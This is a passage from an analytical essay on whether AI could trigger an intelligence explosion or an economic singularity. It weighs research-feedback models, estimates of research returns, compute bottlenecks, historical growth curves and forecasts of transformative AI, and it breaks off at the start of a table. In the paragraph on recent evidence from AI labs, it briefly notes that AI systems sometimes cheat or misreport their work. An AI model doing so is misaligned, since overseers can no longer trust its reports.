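Thorstad replies that the research effort needed to sustain Moore's law was far from constant, rising eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The correction is fair, but it weakens the argument less than he suggests. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies hardware capacity about three million times, so the effort needed for each unit of improvement still fell more than 100,000-fold. That is steep enough for singular growth if machines running on those chips do the research. Thorstad's case against Bostrom depends on a separate claim, that intelligence has grown much more slowly than hardware.

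Bostrom also gave reasons to expect low recalcitrance around the human level. A machine might absorb the whole Library of Congress, run on more hardware, or need only one missing software insight. Thorstad accepts that more data and hardware would help, but sees no reason to think they would be enough to reach superintelligence. He thinks Bostrom offers no evidence that only one insight is missing. Language models have since trained on far more text than any person could read, and they improved enormously without an intelligence explosion, so Thorstad has been right about data so far.

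### Solomonoff's four years to infinity

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, had already built a simple model of an explosion in 1985. Suppose that AI takes over all the work of making computers faster, and that the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers now run twice as fast, so they finish the next doubling in one year, the one after that in half a year, and so on. The total time is

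2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

by which point infinitely many doublings have taken place.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because someone has to manufacture the chips.

| Doublings completed | Speed compared with the start | Months elapsed, no floor | Months elapsed, one-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 24 | 24 |
| 3 | 8 times | 42 | 42 |
| 5 | 32 times | 46.5 | 46.5 |
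| 6 | 64 times | 47.25 | 47.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 47.95 | 51.5 |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 47.99995 | 61.5 |
| Infinitely many | infinite | 48 | never |

The floor makes no difference for the first five doublings. After that, speed doubles once a month, which is exponential growth at 4,096-fold a year. This removes the singularity, but someone living through the fifth year would still find the change rapid. The model's bigger weakness is that it leaves out everything that makes progress harder. Ord notes that Moore's law has needed more and more labour and capital, and that Solomonoff's loop would eventually run into physical limits.

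### The research-feedback equation

Economists put the growing difficulty of research into the model explicitly. They start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth:

dA/dt = δ · Lᵃ · A^(1−b)

For AI, A is the efficiency of the software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing power, and L is the amount of research labour. The constant δ sets how productive each researcher is. The exponent a, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. If a is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find and is above zero if they do.

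With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(−b), so it falls as A rises. Progress slows to less than exponential. But suppose AI can do all the research. The amount of research labour then depends on how much computing power C is available to run the AI researchers and on how efficiently they run, so L = CA. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ · Cᵃ · A^(1+a−b).

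If C is fixed, growth is singular if the exponent 1 + a − b is above 1. This requires a to be greater than b, which means that better software has to add research labour faster than ideas get harder to find.

Each doubling of A takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the one before. In Solomonoff's model a is 1 and b is 0, so each doubling takes half as long. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.5, each takes 93% as long, and if the first doubling takes one year, A becomes infinite after about 15 years. Lowering b to 0.3 cuts that to a little over five years. But if b is 0.7 and a is still 0.6, each doubling takes 7% longer than the last and there is no explosion. Small errors in a or b can therefore shift the forecast date by years or remove the explosion from the forecast.

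The equation describes an explosion in the quantity of AI labour. Ord regards it as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, sees a problem with the same simplification, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could always do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. More copies of an AI may not make up for its inability to do certain tasks.

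### Estimates of the returns to research

Nobody can observe a and b directly, but their ratio, a/b, can be estimated from past growth. Software efficiency grows steadily only if extra researchers exactly offset the rising difficulty of research, and a/b then equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. According to Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, this is how the conventional model is used to infer whether the loop would explode. Tadepalli, for example, estimates that the efficiency of AI models has been rising about 2.5-fold a year while the staff of leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold, which gives a ratio of 1.07 when both growth rates are measured on a logarithmic scale.

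Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concluded that software efficiency was probably growing faster than the research effort behind it, which would mean a ratio above 1. Tadepalli compares the paper's range with several other published estimates.

| Evidence | Central estimate of a/b | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Efficiency of AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
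| Computer vision (two estimates) | 1.2 and 1.26 | 0.4 to 3.6 and 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Several areas of AI (Forethought) | none | 1 to 4 |

Most central estimates of the ratio are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues say in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that if the ratio stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and there were no other obstacles, AI progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls singular growth in software plausible but the evidence for it inconclusive, which still seems about right.

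These ratios also come from a period when research staff roughly doubled each year. In an explosion, the number of AI researchers could grow far faster, and a million researchers who all start today can't build on one another's results as they could if their careers were spread over decades, so the exponent a could be lower than past data suggest.

Tadepalli replaces full automation with two separate conditions. AI has to get more efficient at the research tasks it can already do, and the share of tasks that only people can do has to shrink quickly. Efficiency gains alone aren't enough because research would end up waiting for people, and automating more tasks isn't enough alone because the same computing power would have to cover more work. The efficiency condition is close to its threshold of 1, at 1.07, while the figure for automation is 3.45. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at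 random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. As Tadepalli notes, this is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on how wide a range each input is given. The more useful finding is that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs together.

Cunningham and colleagues check whether an explosion has already begun. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying training compute by 2.7 has typically raised the score by about 6.5 points, and they assume that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. They put the return to research at about 1. The acceleration can then sustain itself only if a 6.5-point gain multiplies research effort by at least 2.7, or about 15% per point.

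The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported getting about four times as much done with AI. That is a gain of 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers were very likely overestimating. But they also think each point has recently become more valuable, which an average over the whole period would not show.

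### Is computing power the bottleneck?

The research-feedback equation leaves out experiments. AI systems that do research need computing power both to run and to test their ideas. If the supply of computing power is fixed, a million of these systems may spend most of their time waiting for results.

How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, more or better researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, for example by choosing experiments more carefully, and an explosion still requires only that a be greater than b. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of computing power limits useful research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require b to be negative, meaning that ideas got easier to find as the field advanced.

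Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to researchers' wages, the companies bought much more of it per employee. On the simplest reading, they were substituting computing for researchers, and σ is 2.58.

But the companies were also training much larger models, so an experiment close to the size of the best model became more expensive even though each calculation became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted these near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The same 27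 data points therefore support either an explosion or a hard limit on progress, depending on whether research needs raw computing power or near-frontier experiments.

The data can't settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training. The result wouldn't change if the true ratio were different but constant, but they warn that a ratio that changed over time could make the frontier estimate badly wrong. The optimistic estimate also depends on how computing prices are calculated, and with a different method it falls to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1.

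Learning more from small experiments could offer a way past the ceiling. If researchers can predict how an idea will work at full scale from a test a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand tests with the computing power that one full-scale test would need. A fixed advantage would only raise the ceiling, but AI that kept getting better at such predictions would keep raising it. Chan and colleagues think this is plausible and say that only more data can settle it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment in which laboratories give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper version would ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both.

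Computing power may also limit the benefits of better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many algorithmic improvements help mainly with very large training runs. If so, AI researchers could discover excellent algorithms and still have to wait for bigger data centres before the algorithms made much difference.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, answer by dropping the assumption that computing power is fixed. In their model, software research also speeds up research in other sectors, and the extra output funds more research. A simulation with full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere produces a singularity within six years. This still happens with bottlenecks, as long as AI takes over tasks fast enough. That makes a permanent ceiling less likely, but a six-year process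 involving other industries would give people much more time to react than the scenario Whitfill and Wu examine, who ask whether software alone can explode in the short run, before anyone builds more hardware.

### Ord's result on generation time

Most of these equations treat improvement as continuous, as if each gain in efficiency immediately sped up the search for the next one. In practice, someone has to design, train and deploy a new system first. Ord calls the length of each cycle the generation time and shows that it largely determines whether growth can be singular.

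If A grows continuously according to the equation dA/dt = A², starting from A = 1, it reaches infinity at the end of the first year. If improvements instead arrive once a year, each adding A² to A, the sequence is 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442 and so on. This is much faster than exponential growth, but every number in the sequence is finite. No rule for the size of the yearly improvements can make A infinite in a finite time, because a finite number of finite steps never adds up to infinity.

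Singular growth therefore needs infinitely many cycles in a finite time. Ord proves that singular growth happens exactly when two conditions hold. The lengths of the cycles must add up to a finite total, which he calls the Zeno condition, and capability must grow without limit. Solomonoff's series of 2, 1, ½ and so on meets the Zeno condition, but cycles of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on don't, because their sum grows past any limit even though the cycles shrink towards zero.

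The size of each improvement hardly affects whether growth is singular. Suppose the generation times are 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, and each cycle multiplies A by 2ᴬ. Growth is extremely fast but never singular. If the nth cycle instead takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A, growth is singular, but it takes about a century to reach infinity and looks unremarkable for nearly all of that time. Whether growth is singular is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Ord makes the related point that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress and many of the same risks.

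Ord thinks it very unlikely that people or machines can push generation times arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but if the underlying model stays the same, the gains will soon run out. Better training methods take months to pay off, and a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines would take decades. He considers a sequence of four phases plausible:

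- Human researchers drive exponential growth.
- AI takes over more of the work and shortens the generation time, so growth becomes superexponential.
- The generation time reaches its floor, and growth becomes exponential again but much faster than before.
- Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

An intelligence explosion could stall well below the highest intelligence that physics allows if it runs out of useful training data or reaches the limits of neural networks or silicon chips.

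The estimates of a/b describe returns at the levels of AI that researchers have observed, but singular growth also depends on returns at every higher level. Ord treats a ratio above 1 as evidence for an explosion but warns that no measurement over a limited period can confirm one or rule it out. He suggests that governments could require laboratories to report their generation times.

He also warns that some measures of intelligence can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. A system that fails once in 100 tasks completes about 100 tasks between failures, and one that fails once in 1,000 completes about 1,000. If the system stops failing, the figure becomes infinite, although its success rate has risen only from 99.9% to 100%. The time horizon used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has a similar weakness. It is the length of task, measured in human working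 time, that an AI completes half the time. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer task in the test, but it could still be worse than people at learning on the job or at creative work.

### Thorstad's case against the explosion

Thorstad thinks it improbable that the intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds that of people by orders of magnitude. He argues that a claim this strong needs extraordinary evidence, and he gives four reasons to expect growth to slow long before machines reach that level.

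**Ideas get harder to find.** In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty approved drugs. By the 2000s it produced less than one. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem, not from who works on it. He is right, but the research-feedback equation already includes this difficulty as b. A new drug doesn't add researchers, so each advance leaves the same number of them facing a harder problem, whereas AI software that becomes twice as efficient can supply twice as many AI researchers. Even Thorstad's example of Moore's law implies a/b of about 5, since an eighteenfold increase in effort sustained a three-millionfold increase in hardware. The objection rules out an automatic explosion of the kind Good described, but not one in which a is greater than b.

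**A single bottleneck can limit the whole process.** If nine-tenths of a process becomes infinitely fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole process is only ten times faster. This is probably Thorstad's best argument against an explosion in the near future. Chan and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If AI did that 26% instantly and didn't help with the rest, the whole would be only 1.35 times faster. If AI did 99% instantly, it would be 100 times faster. The speed of automation matters more than its present level, and going from 1% to 26% in five months is very fast. Nobody knows whether the last few per cent will be much harder to automate. Training runs are an obvious candidate for a lasting bottleneck,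 since they can take three months or more.

**Physical limits.** Thorstad points out that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that they are hard to keep cool, and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. These limits would slow Solomonoff's loop, which depends on faster hardware. They matter less for an explosion in software, which can take place on existing chips. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI matched expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of them with the computing power it already has. Software must have limits too, but Thorstad doesn't show that they are close.

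**Capability grows more slowly than its inputs.** Thorstad cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power brought at best linear improvements. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, and he doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He is right that defenders of the argument need to explain what such a number would mean. But as with Ord's chess ratings, the slow growth may come from the choice of scale. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem by asking how much each extra point of capability adds to research. Their index also rises only linearly when computing power grows exponentially, but that would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration if each point made research 15% more productive.

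The remaining objection is that the argument needs extraordinary evidence, and there is more evidence now than when Thorstad wrote. At Anthropic, AI wrote a few per cent of approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. In the company's comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coders had risen a hundredfold in six months. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days, and AI systems sometimes cheat or misreport their work.

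Chan and colleagues conclude that the gains haven't yet reached the threshold for an explosion but are probably approaching it. Thorstad could accept this and still reject the singularity hypothesis, on the same grounds as his objection to Chalmers. Evidence that AI is accelerating its own development in 2026 doesn't show that the acceleration will last through several orders of magnitude, as the hypothesis requires. His argument is much weaker against a smaller explosion that makes research ten times faster for a year or two and then fades.

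## Does economic growth point to a singularity?

Only a few years of data exist on the feedback loop in which AI helps to build better AI. A similar loop may have operated through most of human history, in which people had ideas and those ideas helped to feed more people. Several researchers have therefore looked for signs of a coming singularity in records of population and economic output that go back thousands of years.

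### The doomsday formula

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. With N for the number of people and t for the year, their formula is

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

As t approaches 2026.87, which is Friday 13 November 2026, the divisor approaches zero and N goes to infinity. The margin of error on that date was five and a half years either way. For 1960, the bracket equals 66.87, and raising it to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, so N is about 2.8 billion, compared with a true figure of about 3 billion.

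The three, who worked in an electrical engineering department, expected such a curve because people can communicate. Animals that compete for food usually multiply more slowly as they become more crowded, but a larger human population might form a stronger coalition against nature and grow faster. On this theory, technology would always keep up with the demand for food, and our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

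The date has now passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive.

| Start of year | Population from the formula | Actual population | Growth rate the formula requires | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 billion | 1.6 billion | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion | 14% | 1.0% |
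| 2026 | 205 billion | 8.3 billion | 114% | 0.8% |

The population growth rate fell below the formula's prediction well before the population itself did. The rate peaked at about 2.1% in the late 1960s and then fell, whereas the formula predicted that it would double each time the years remaining until 2026 halved. But growth in the 1960s had been faster than predicted, so the population stayed above the curve for decades. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms found that it was still above the curve in 1994.

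The formula failed because people began to have fewer children as they became richer. Births per woman fell from about five in the early 1950s to about two and a half in the late 2010s. Von Foerster and colleagues had thought that reducing family size to just above two children would require a deliberate control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", and mentioned proposals for legislation and heavy taxes. In most countries, birth rates fell far without anything so drastic.

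### More people, more ideas, more people

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave the curve a basis in economics. An invention costs the same however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many ideas. The growth rate of technology, A, is then proportional to the population, p:

(dA/dt) ÷ A = g·p,

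where g is each person's research productivity.

Kremer adds Malthus's assumption that population grows until income per person falls back to a fixed level. Land is limited, so output is A·pᵅ with α below 1, and income per person is A·p^(α−1). Keeping that income constant means that population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, which gives

(dp/dt) ÷ p = [g/(1−α)]·p.

The growth rate of population is therefore proportional to population itself. Multiplying both sides by p gives dp/dt proportional to p², which is singular growth. The solution, known as hyperbolic growth, is a constant divided by the time left until the singularity. This is the doomsday formula with an exponent of 1 instead of 0.99.

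The long-run figures fit surprisingly well. In Kremer's table, population rose about 750-fold between 10,000 BC and 1960, from 4 million to 3 billion, and its growth rate rose about 450-fold. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another after the last ice age. Those that started with more people, such as the Old World, advanced faster technologically than those with fewer, such as Tasmania. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on extending a curve, but there are only a handful of regions, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals.

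The mechanism can still work if ideas become somewhat harder to find. Kremer calculates that if each invention adds a fixed amount to A, instead of a fixed percentage, the growth rate is proportional to roughly p^(2/3), which still produces a singularity. But the mechanism stops working with the fall in birth rates, because more output no longer leads to more people. Kremer's fuller model allows for this by letting income rise gradually until people choose smaller families.

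A richer society no longer has more children, but it could build more computers. If AI running on them could do research, more output would again produce more ideas. The research-feedback equation describes the same loop inside an AI company. Historical population data can't show whether machines will be able to replace researchers, so the historical argument depends on a separate forecast about AI.

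### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson thought that economic history looked more like a few long periods of steady exponential growth than one accelerating curve. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) used estimates of world output that DeLong (1998) had built from population figures, but replaced the oldest ones with newer estimates going back two million years. He found three periods of steady exponential growth, which he called modes.

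| Growth mode | Time for output to double | Date it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

Each growth mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If the next is faster by a similar factor, the world economy will double every one to three weeks. Hanson calculated several possible dates for the change, mostly between 2067 and 2120, though one method gave 1976 and 1996, which had already passed.

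Hanson's model missed the data by 1.7% on average, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, which reached infinity in 2004. But his model has more adjustable parameters, so it should fit better. Its forecast of a doubling in weeks comes from only three earlier jumps in speed, one of them from the growth of animal brains to that of human hunting bands. The industrial mode also looks wrong. Hanson wrote that output was doubling only every 15 years because the economy was still moving slowly towards a doubling time of 6.3 years, but after 2000 output took about 19 years to double.

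A sequence of exponential modes can itself lead to a singularity. If each mode lasts for about the same number of doublings, and those doublings are a hundred times faster than in the previous mode, infinitely many modes would fit into a finite time. This is Toby Ord's Zeno condition. Hanson expected physical limits to stop such a sequence within a few decades of the next transition.

### Roodman's explosion in 2047

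David Roodman built the most careful version of the accelerating curve for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) uses estimates of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. Its main series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC (4 million people at a subsistence income of $400 each) to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars.

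With y for GWP, his model is roughly

growth rate of y = s·y^B + δ + random shocks.

The constant s sets the strength of the feedback, and δ allows for depreciation. Any B above zero makes growth speed up as the economy gets larger and can produce a singularity. Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each tenfold increase in output multiplies the feedback part of growth by about 3.5.

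The random shocks represent events such as plagues and wars. Roodman borrowed the mathematics from finance, where analysts use it to price stock options, because it tracks how a shock at one moment changes everything that follows. A plague that delays an invention also delays the later inventions that depend on it. Starting from 10,000 BC, some of his simulated histories exploded before 3000 BC and others had not by AD 5000.

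Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make an explosion to infinity possible rather than inevitable. But in the model's projections from 2019, the median date of the explosion was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the chance that it would never happen was about 1 in 10⁶⁹. That figure reflects only the uncertainty within the model, not the chance that the model itself is wrong.

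Roodman tested his growth model by repeatedly fitting it to the data up to a given date and checking its forecast for the next one. Actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the simulations, which suggests that the industrial revolution was more than random variation around a smooth trend. Since 1990, output has been persistently low compared with the forecasts. A smooth curve with B = 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 has a growth rate of about 6.5% in 2019 and nearly 9% in 2026, but the world economy has typically grown at around 3%.

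Roodman still thinks acceleration is easier to explain than steady growth. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If investment doubles all four, output quadruples to four units, because twice the inputs are used with twice the technology. Investing those four units in each of the four factors raises each from 2 to 6, and output becomes 6 × 6 = 36. Standard growth models avoid this acceleration by assuming that technology and labour grow at fixed rates, whatever happens to the economy.

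The best evidence for those models is that American income per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820. Some economists attribute steady growth to a growing population, which supplies more researchers as ideas get harder to find. But American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s without a matching slowdown in income growth. Roodman therefore thinks it is hard to rule out that the last two centuries were a pause in a longer acceleration.

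He doesn't expect infinite output, because real innovations take time to spread. He reads the infinity as a sign that the model stops working outside the conditions it was fitted to, and that the economy is less stable than it looks. If growth does explode again, he thinks AI is the most plausible cause. But when he added natural resources that the economy could use up, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse.

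### Garfinkel's objections to the ancient data

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in the longtermist community, doubted that anyone knew enough about ancient growth to fit such curves. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what seemed to be a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Archaeological data gave little evidence of hyperbolic growth before the industrial revolution, and the best-grounded datasets were weak evidence against it.

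The trend is fragile enough that changing one number can reverse it. In Kremer's table, population doubled about every 1,850 years between 10,000 BC and AD 1, then about every 1,130 years until 1500, which looks like acceleration. The table has 170 million people in AD 1. If the real number was 255 million, or 50% more, the doubling times become 1,670 and 2,030 years, which means growth slowed. An error of that size is entirely possible, since the doomsday formula gives only 95 million for the same year.

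Garfinkel concluded that a single transition around the industrial revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration. Yakovenko's later paper, *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, partly supports this. It finds that population at first grew exponentially, then gradually sped up, and became hyperbolic only around 1700. Extending the hyperbolic part still gives a singularity in 2030, so a curve can fit three centuries of data well and still produce a useless forecast.

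The AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too noisy to use, but argued that dropping them removed only one piece of evidence for acceleration. He thought that three separate exponentials needed too many parameters and fitted the data after 1500 badly. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, as in Kremer's model, although any B above zero can lead to a singularity. Roodman accepted that growth might speed up in episodes, and even that the episodes might all be over.

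Roodman also argued that a forecaster who gives his model even a little weight should take extreme outcomes more seriously, because the model's average forecast of future output is infinite. This seems the weakest part of his reply, since the infinity comes from the range where he thinks the model breaks down. Garfinkel's objection is strong against using 2047 as a date, but weaker against the modest claim that growth has sped up dramatically at least once and could do so again. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, who helped to lead Open Philanthropy, still found the old data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

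### Davidson's probability and Nordhaus's tests

Open Philanthropy wanted a better forecast of when transformative AI would arrive because the date affected how it divided money among causes. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defined explosive growth as gross world product rising by more than 30% a year, which would double it about every two years and eight months. He put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%, based on a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and a more than one-in-three chance that explosive growth would follow if it did. He thought that without such AI, growth was more likely to slow.

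For most of the past 10,000 years, a larger economy could support more workers as well as more capital and technology, which led to further growth. Falling birth rates broke this loop, and Davidson's case relies on AI restoring it by replacing workers. He admits that 30% growth is far outside anything on record. But the growth rate has risen greatly over history, and he thinks 120 years of steady growth are too few to show that it can't rise again. This is a reason to keep the possibility open, but it provides little basis for choosing between a probability of 10% and one of 60%.

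In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that a growth explosion had begun. He argued that whether one happens depends on how easily computers and software can replace other inputs. If they can do so easily, businesses spend a growing share of their money on computing as it gets cheaper, and its rapid progress lifts the whole economy. If they can't, that share shrinks and slower sectors hold back growth. Suppose a meal requires fixed amounts of computing and cooking that each cost a dollar. Free computing would halve the cost of the meal, but further progress in computers couldn't reduce it any more.

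A reader's summary in *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* lists six of the signs Nordhaus tested in the version published in 2021.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the data showed |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Yes, but it would take about a century to approach 100% |
| Capital gets much cheaper | Only slowly, apart from computers |
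| Capital grows relative to output | It was slowly shrinking |
| Computing and software become a larger share of capital | Yes, but they would need over a century to dominate |
| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing |

Another reader counted two passes among the seven tests in the published article. The data also passed two of the six tests in the 2015 version. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity, which he defined as growth above 20% a year, was not near.

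The tests are good evidence that computers had not set off an explosion in economic growth by the late 2010s. They are much weaker evidence about AI that can do most of a person's job, because the figures come from an economy without such AI. Extending the slow rise in capital's share of income for another century assumes that computers will keep replacing workers at the old rate, and people who expect an explosion reject that assumption.

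### How quickly would capable AI raise growth?

Some sceptics accept that AI will become very capable but still expect growth to change slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products and spreading those products through the economy. The last stage depends on how fast people, companies and laws can change. Factories took decades to benefit much from electricity, because owners first had to rearrange buildings designed around a central steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a 2024 survey which found that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but implied that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

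Kapoor and Narayanan developed the argument with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think the pace of that transformation will depend mostly on how quickly people and organisations change. They also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. If that gap lasts, companies will need people for a large part of their work, and faster progress on the checkable part will add less and less.

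The Australian economist John Quiggin has been sceptical for much longer. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), he complained of Kurzweil's "high nonsense to signal ratio". He saw little need to change his review of Kurzweil's book when he republished it in *Singularity review repost* (2012). In October 2026, he published a post called "The Singularity has been postponed".

People who expect faster growth have two main replies. The first is that AI research can speed up before the rest of the economy adopts AI. AI companies own the computers, employ the people who understand the systems, and don't need hospitals or courts to change their procedures. At Anthropic, AI has already taken over research work far faster than factories adopted electric motors. This is a strong argument about AI research, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also take the automation of that research seriously,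 without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. But the argument doesn't show that faster growth in the rest of the economy would follow quickly.

The second reply is that an AI able to do a whole office job might join a company much as a new employee does, whereas factory owners had to rebuild around the electric motor. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that such "drop-in" workers could arrive before companies had finished adapting to weaker AI, so the economic effect might come in a jump. These workers would remove much of the delay in adopting AI for work that people do on a computer. Building, nursing and farming would also need capable robots, which someone would have to manufacture. Licensing rules and legal liability would slow adoption even in some office jobs, however good the AI was.

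A growth explosion might show up in economic statistics only late. Suppose that a fully automated sector makes up 1% of the economy and doubles every year, while the rest grows by 3% a year. The whole economy grows by 4% in the first year, which could be mistaken for ordinary good growth. After three years it is growing by nearly 10% a year, and after six years by 37%. Christiano made a similar calculation in his reply to Garfinkel, though he still thought a very fast takeoff unlikely.

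The calculation assumes that the sector keeps doubling as it grows from 1% of the economy to a third of it. Hanson pointed out that parts of the economy have often grown much faster than the whole, but almost always slowed down once the size of the wider economy limited them. By his count, farming and industry are the only exceptions in the last ten thousand years. To be a third exception, an automated sector would need enough energy, materials and customers to keep doubling after the easiest work has run out.

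## Models that put a date on transformative AI

Davidson's forecast of explosive growth depended partly on the probability that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by 2100, which he couldn't get from economic history. Open Philanthropy had used such a probability since 2016, when Holden Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more and made AI risk one of the organisation's priorities. But his figure was a judgement, and nobody else could check the steps behind it. Over the next few years, his colleagues tried to build models with inputs that other people could dispute one at a time.

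Kurzweil had named a single year for the Singularity, whereas Open Philanthropy's researchers gave a probability for every year, which is more useful to a funder. Suppose a scholarship programme will produce its first experienced researchers in 2036, and they will be useful only if transformative AI hasn't arrived yet. If the chance of its arriving by then is 15%, the programme keeps 85% of its expected value. If the chance is 60%, the funder might do more good by supporting a project that finishes sooner.

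### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated the most influential of these models in September 2020 as a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. She asked when it would become affordable to train a neural network large enough to be transformative, by which she meant able to raise world economic growth to roughly 20% or 30% a year. The brain is the only known example of a system with the necessary abilities, so she used it to estimate how much computation the training would take.

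Ajeya Cotra started from Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second for the brain. She assumed that engineers would do somewhat worse than evolution had, and set her central estimate for a transformative AI at 10¹⁶ operations per second, with a wide margin on both sides.

That figure covers only running the AI, and nobody knew how much training it would need. Cotra therefore gave a weight to each of six hypotheses, or anchors.

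| Anchor | What sets the amount of training | Weight |
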